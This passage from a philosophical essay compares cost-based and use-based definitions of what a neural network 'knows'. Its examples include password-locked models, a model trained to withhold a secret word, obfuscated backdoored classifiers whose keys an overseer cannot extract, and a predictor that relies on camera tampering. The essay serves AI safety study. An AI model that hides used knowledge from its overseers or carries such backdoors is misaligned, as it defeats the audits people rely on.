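One could also accept that knowledge depends on the elicitor and always say who that is. Physicists do this with speed, and they don't consider it a faulty concept as a result. A passenger walking forward on a train travelling at 100 km/h might be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the platform. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper on machine learning in physics, takes a similar view of the information that real systems can use.

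On this view, "the network knows p" is short for something like "in December 2026, the network knew p for an auditor who had the weights and $10,000 but no training record".

The comparison with speed is imperfect, however. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert a speed relative to the train into one relative to the platform, but no such rule converts Ben's cost of extraction into Anna's. Extra resources can't raise the cost of extraction, because an elicitor may leave them unused, but it may be impossible to rank two elicitors whose resources differ. Gaussian elimination and averaging, for example, each found a parity that the other missed.

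Some philosophers hold that ordinary claims about human knowledge are relative too. According to *epistemic contextualism*, whether it is true to say that somebody "knows" something depends partly on the speaker's situation. In an example by Keith DeRose, a man remembers that his bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. He can truly say that he knows the bank opens on Saturdays if little depends on it, and that he doesn't know if a mistake would have serious consequences, although his memory is the same in both cases.

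Contextualism supports the idea that the truth of "it knows" can change while the knower stays the same. But in the bank example, the answer changes with how good the man's evidence has to be, and how well anyone can read his mind makes no difference. Anna and Ben could have the same standards and the same stakes and still get different answers about the locked file, because only Anna has the key.

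The budget is a closer match for the stakes in DeRose's example. Higher stakes make it harder for the man to count as knowing, but they make it easier for the network, because an inspector looking for weapon instructions should allow a larger budget than one looking for a recipe.

### A standard elicitor

People could agree on one elicitor for every case, as cryptographers did for proofs of knowledge, instead of naming one each time. They would then have to justify their choice.

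Aaronson (2011) makes the best-developed case for polynomial time in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which has almost 13 million digits. "The first prime larger than that" also describes exactly one number, and one could write a program certain to find it eventually, yet nobody would have called it a known prime. Aaronson suggests the difference is that people had a fast way to write out the digits of the first number, but no method they could prove was fast for the second.

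He also gives a reason for drawing the line between polynomial and exponential time. The difference between n steps and 2n steps depends too much on the machine and on how one counts. The difference between finite and infinite computation is too coarse, because it ignores things people care about, such as the gap between finding a solution and checking one. The polynomial-exponential line avoids both problems and is also robust. In 1965 Alan Cobham showed that a few simple functions and a few ways of combining them produce exactly the functions a computer can calculate in polynomial time. We can therefore assume that someone who knows two efficient methods also knows how to use one after the other, without concluding that they can compute everything.

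This standard still leaves much open. It concerns families of questions, and one question can belong to several. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to "is this large number composite?", which people find hard, and to "is this large number ending in 0 composite?", which they find easy. Aaronson concludes that somebody knows the answer if they have a fast method for some such family and recognise that the question belongs to it. Similarly, Ben has a fast method for reading the town's name in the self-decrypting file, but he first has to recognise that the file contains its own key. Polynomial time also doesn't specify whether the standard elicitor has Anna's key, a quantum computer or the training record.

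A share of the training budget would be more concrete. Christiano and colleagues already set a similar limit when they ask for a model that answers questions honestly, takes about as much computation to train as the original, and runs in about the same time. This is a sensible practical target, since few developers would pay several times the cost of a model just to question it.

Defining knowledge by an extraction budget tied to training cost has odd results. Suppose two companies end up with identical weights, but one spent $1 million on training and the other wasted computing and spent $100 million. If the budget is 1% of the training cost, a fact that costs $50,000 to extract is known to the second company's network but not to the first's. Basing the budget on the lowest possible training cost would remove this difference. But then, as training became cheaper, the budget would shrink,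 and an unchanged network would count as knowing less.

Aaronson's discussion of waterfalls helps somewhat in choosing an elicitor. Some philosophers have argued that a waterfall can be interpreted as playing chess by labelling its states as positions and moves. Aaronson replies that using the waterfall would require a program to translate chess positions into states of the water and later states back into moves, and that this program would almost certainly have to do all the chess computation itself. He conjectures that for every chess program that uses a waterfall, there is another that plays as well and about as fast without one.

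This resembles the second clause of the cost-based definition, but Aaronson applies it to every reader at once. Comparing costs can therefore sometimes give an answer that doesn't depend on who is asking. Nobody has the pad any more, so the pad file is no more useful than a waterfall to anyone trying to identify the five-letter town. The locked file, by contrast, makes Anna's task far easier.

Aaronson also argues that calling one computation equivalent to another means little unless the translator is too weak to do the whole computation itself. This is a good reason to prefer weak probes, but many probes are weak enough, and the principle doesn't determine which of them should be the standard.

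### Whose limits count

Philosophers who study logical omniscience also have reason to take limited computing power seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* describes the usual formal theory, in which a person knows whatever is true in every possible world that fits their information. A mathematical theorem is true in every possible world, so the theory implies that everybody knows every theorem. Likewise, the locked file's public key and ciphertext determine the sentence, so Ben would know the town is Dover as soon as he read those numbers.

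In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) show what is wrong with this using a story in which Moriarty, Sherlock Holmes's enemy, will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem within seconds. Moriarty has left the answer on a note nearby, and Watson should obviously look at it. But the standard theory of rational choice assumes that Watson is already certain of every logical truth, which implies that the note is no use to him.

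It is tempting to require only that people accept the *obvious* consequences of what they believe. Elga and Rayo explain why this doesn't work. Let q(A) be a person's confidence in A, and suppose they are never less confident in an obvious consequence than in the statement it follows from. Then for a chain of obvious steps from A₁ to Aₙ,

> q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ)

so they must be at least as confident in the last statement as in the first, however long the chain is. Ben could factor the public number by trying one divisor after another, and every step would be obvious. There would just be more steps than anyone could carry out.

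In *Logical omniscience as infeasibility* (2014), Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets proposed one solution, a test for theories of knowledge based on the size of proofs. Roughly, a theory passes if, whenever it implies that somebody knows a statement, the statement has a proof whose size is at most polynomial in the size of the knowledge claim.

Elga and Rayo develop a different solution, which goes back to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. They ask under what conditions a person has access to a piece of information. Suppose two people who can both spell "dreamt" are doing a crossword and need an English word ending in MT. One writes it in at once, and the other can't think of anything. The second person would still say yes if you asked whether "dreamt" ends in MT, so they have access to the spelling for answering that question but not for filling in the blanks. An earlier paper, *Fragmentation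 and information access* (Elga and Rayo 2019), uses the same idea to explain the difference between knowing a fact and knowing how to do something.

This works well for networks. A password-locked model has access to its coding ability only when the password is in the prompt. The plain file's journey planner has access to the town's name for choosing a train, though it may be unable to answer "which town is it?" A general theory of access may be hard to find, however. Schwarz also wants to replace the assumption that everything is instantly accessible, but doubts that one can always do so without going into the details of how a particular mind works.

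All this work makes knowledge depend on the knower's resources. Ben's limited computing power explains why *Ben* doesn't know that the town is Dover, but it doesn't show whether the network knows. Someone who argues that the network is ignorant because Ben can't factor a number is mistakenly applying Ben's limit to the network. This mistake is easy to make with language models because the user's prompt also sets the conditions in which the model works. For example, the password in a password-locked model's prompt is side information for the user and a condition of access for the model.

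### The network as its own elicitor

If the knower's own limits are the ones that count, the network can serve as its own elicitor. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2011) discusses a definition of this kind, called *algorithmic knowledge*. Each agent has its own procedure for answering questions and, roughly, knows a statement if the procedure returns "yes" for it.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, adds a budget. A system in state r knows how to do a task τ to standard q if

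> w(r, τ, q, λ) ≤ b

where w is the least work the system itself needs, b is the limit on its work, and λ is the longest extra input it may receive. The limit on input serves the same purpose as the second clause of the cost-based definition. If λ is 40 bits, somebody could type in the five letters of "Dover", and the system would only have to repeat them.

Whether a network knows something depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Suppose a program sends a language model a series of prompts, checks its answers and returns the best one. Writing the prompts is outside help if the system is only the model, but part of the system's own work if it includes the program. Sunehag observes that people who say a model knows something sometimes mean the weights and sometimes the whole arrangement. The network doesn't know the town's name if the boundary contains only the locked file, but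 it does if the boundary also contains a decrypting program and Anna's key. Anna and Ben get the same answer once they choose the same boundary.

These definitions still require the network to perform a task or answer a question. Aaronson recounts a difficulty that Stalnaker found with this. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, for example by working out 40² − 3², but can't quickly name the prime factors of 1,591. The two answers have the same content, so it is unclear whether these people know the factors. Stalnaker pointed out that we want to say what somebody knows even when nobody asks. The SmartVault's predictor makes the problem worse, because it can't answer questions at all. The use-based definition avoids this problem because it defines knowledge by what the network's computation relies on.

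### What it means to use a fact

Christiano and colleagues give the fullest account of this idea in the 2021 report that introduced the vault. They list features that together strongly suggest a model knows something. For tampering with the camera, the central ones are:

- Tampering matters to the task. The best prediction would be different if there were no tampering.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks whether there is tampering.
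- The model has a lower loss *because* the feature tracks tampering.
- On the plan in question, the model's prediction is good because of that same feature.

The rest of the list concerns the question, which must be clear and about something real whose effects people roughly understand. Its possible answers must be very different from each other. The model must also understand how people use the relevant words.

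Suppose a robber steals the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera. One number in the predictor's activations, F, is 1 when there is a photograph and 0 otherwise. Later layers use F to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond. If a researcher changes F to 0, the model predicts that the camera will show an empty pedestal. The camera still shows a diamond, so the loss goes up.

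A second number, G, is also 1 whenever there is a photograph. A probe could detect the tampering equally well from F or G. But no later layer reads G, so changing it has no effect on the prediction, and only F is evidence that the predictor uses the fact.

The last criterion is about the particular case. The prediction of a visible diamond is right here only because the robber left the photograph. If the robber had taken the diamond without leaving the photograph, the same prediction would have been wrong. The criterion rules out a predictor that usually tracks tampering but got this picture right by luck.

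Sunehag generalizes the researcher's experiment. A run of a system depends on a stored component if replacing the component with some valid alternative changes the output, the amount of work, whether the run finishes, or what the system saves for later. This condition is weaker than the one in the 2021 report because the change doesn't have to make the result worse. Sunehag shows that if a component reduces the minimum work a task needs, at least one successful run that uses only that minimum depends on the component. The reverse doesn't hold, because a run may depend on a component even though the system could do the task another way with no more work.

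The experiment can also miss something the network uses. If a journey planner stores the town's name three times and uses the majority value, changing any one copy has no effect. The researcher has to change at least two copies at once, and so has to know that they store the same name.

Of the five definitions that Fierro and colleagues discuss, J. L. Austin's is the closest to this one. They take him to mean that knowing something is holding a true belief that helps with correct and relevant predictions. Two of the others have requirements that the use-based definition avoids. One requires a model to believe everything that follows from what it believes, so a model that believed a statement giving Anna's public number would also have to believe the statement giving its prime factors. Another requires justification, which they interpret to mean that the model must be at least partly interpretable.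 Knowledge then depends on the elicitor again, since a model has to be interpretable *to* somebody.

Christiano and colleagues don't offer their list of criteria as a formal definition of knowledge. They write that the criteria aren't necessary and might not be sufficient, and for now they leave the final decision to human judgement. This is enough for their purpose of finding cases where a proposed training method clearly fails, but not for certifying that a particular network knows nothing dangerous. A developer could also exploit the remaining vagueness to excuse a failure, as Christiano later warned.

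The use-based definition still requires someone to specify the network's task, the inputs it receives and where its boundary lies. The questioner's concepts can matter too. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that "miasma" causes flu questioning an AI that understands viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because people use the word for whatever causes such outbreaks, but it should say no if somebody poisoned them. Someone has to decide how the two sets of concepts correspond before asking what the AI knows about miasma. But none of this depends on the questioner's computer, budget or decryption keys.

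### Facts that a network stores and never uses

Suppose the programmer makes a fifth file and writes "The town is Dover" in plain letter codes in a row of weights that no other part of the network reads. Ben can find the sentence in minutes, so the network knows it under the cost-based definition. The network doesn't know it under the use-based definition, because it would plan the same journeys if "Paris" replaced "Dover" in that row.

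The use-based answer is closer to the ordinary idea of knowledge. Someone who has never seen or heard of the sentence tattooed on their back doesn't know what it says, though anyone behind them can read it. The cost-based answer is more useful for preventing leaks. If the row contained customers' bank details, the company would have little reason to care whether the network used them.

For fixed facts like this one, "tracks" needs a slightly different meaning. The town's name is the same for every input, so no feature of the computation can vary with it, and we have to compare versions of the network instead. If the programmer had written "Paris", the plain file's planner would have sent people to Paris, while the fifth file's planner would have behaved just as it does now.

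Real language models are seldom as clear-cut. Gekhman and colleagues' classifier picked out some right answers that the model had never given in 1,000 attempts. The model may still have used those answers in its predictions. Suppose it gave the right name a probability of 1 in 4,000, when without the stored fact it would have given it 1 in a million. It would rarely say the name, yet its loss would be about 8 bits lower whenever the name came up in the text it was predicting. The stored fact would then be improving the model's predictions, and somebody would have to decide how much improvement is enough to count as knowledge.

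### Facts that a network uses and nobody can read

The obfuscated classifier from the backdoor game is the opposite case. The honest version uses a secret key to compute every answer, but no bounded elicitor without side information can extract the key. The network therefore knows the key by the use-based definition, but not by the cost-based definition for any such elicitor.

The use-based answer lets us say that the network knows something the overseer can't get out, just as the spy knew something the interrogators couldn't extract. The cost-based definition ruled this out. The use-based answer requires a broad notion of a "feature", because the key in an obfuscated program needn't appear in any one place. Christiano and colleagues set no limit on how complicated a feature may be. But a feature must lower the loss, so not everything the weights determine counts. For example, "the result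 of decrypting this row" doesn't count as a feature of the locked file, because nothing in the network depends on that result.

The drawback is that the overseer may be unable to tell whether the definition applies. In the proof about the backdoor game, the middle program never uses the full key and the honest program does, but no feasible test can distinguish them after obfuscation. So an overseer given one of the obfuscated programs can't feasibly determine whether it uses the full key, and therefore whether it knows that key.

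A cost-based claim is easier to check when it is about particular methods. If an auditor spends $10,000 on a list of methods and they all fail, the failure is a definite result about those methods. Under the use-based definition, the same failure could mean either that the network doesn't know the fact or that it uses the fact in a form the methods can't read. The cost of extraction isn't part of that definition, but it still limits what anyone can find out about the network's knowledge.

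### Patterns that nobody can see

Daniel Dennett argues in the essay *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing every bit, whether or not anyone can find it.

Suppose somebody encrypts a novel of a million letters, stored as 8 million bits, with a pseudorandom stream made from a 128-bit seed. Ordinary software can compress the novel to less than 3 million bits, so the compressed novel, the seed and a short program for rebuilding the ciphertext describe the ciphertext in less than half its length. By Dennett's definition the ciphertext therefore contains a real pattern, although it looks like noise to a bounded reader without the seed. If they had instead used a one-time pad as long as the novel, the ciphertext would almost certainly have no shorter description and so no pattern.

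This supports the view that what a file contains doesn't depend on who can read it. But containing a pattern isn't the same as knowing something, since a telephone directory is full of patterns and knows nothing.

Dennett was mainly concerned with belief, and his account of it is closer to the use-based definition. He thought we are right to say that something has a belief when saying so helps us predict what it will do. If we suppose that the self-decrypting file's planner believes the town is Dover, we can predict where it will send people, but supposing the same about the locked file's planner doesn't help us predict what it will do.

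Dennett did allow some dependence on the observer. He thought two people could attribute different beliefs to somebody, each predicting some things well and others badly, with no further fact to settle who was right. But they would be disagreeing about how best to describe the same behaviour, and not because one of them had a decryption key.

### Where the two definitions disagree

The two definitions can disagree in either direction. If somebody can read a fact but the network doesn't use it, the network knows the fact under the cost-based definition but not under the use-based one. This case matters most to people who worry about what a thief could get out of the weights. If the network uses a fact that an overseer can't read, it knows the fact only under the use-based definition. That case matters most to people who want to catch a model hiding something.

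The table is for a budget that covers a long search through the weights but not breaking a cipher. The table also leaves out what people already know without the network, such as Snoogle's signing key.

| Fact and how the network stores it | Cost-based: knows it for | Cost-based: doesn't know it for | Use-based | Where the definitions disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town's name in plain letters, which the planner reads | Anyone with the weights | Nobody with the weights | Knows | Nowhere |
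| Town's name encrypted, with its key in the file | Anyone with the weights | Nobody with the weights | Knows | Nowhere |
| Town's name encrypted, with the key in Anna's drawer | Anna; an unbounded elicitor | Ben | Doesn't know | For Anna and the unbounded elicitor |
| Town's name under a one-time pad that no longer exists | Nobody | Everybody | Doesn't know | Nowhere |
| Town's name in plain letters, in a row that nothing reads | Anyone with the weights | Nobody with the weights | Doesn't know | For anyone with the weights |
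| Whether two coins differ, spread over two neurons | A probe that can multiply | A linear probe | Knows only if later layers use the combination | For the linear probe if they use it; for the multiplying probe if they don't |
| How to make a trigger for the signature backdoor | An unbounded elicitor | Every bounded elicitor | Doesn't know | For the unbounded elicitor |
| Collisions in an honest network with a random first layer | An unbounded elicitor | Every bounded elicitor | Doesn't know | For the unbounded elicitor |
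| Secret key inside the honest obfuscated classifier | An unbounded elicitor | Every bounded elicitor | Knows | For every bounded elicitor |
| That 561 is composite, in a network running the Fermat test | Nobody, since it is as easy to work out without the network | Everybody | Doesn't know | Nowhere |
| Secret word in a model trained to withhold it | Someone who uses hints and activations | Someone who only asks for the word | Knows | For the person who only asks |
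| Tampering, in a predictor that relies on it | Someone with an honest reporter | The vault's owner, without one | Knows | For the owner |
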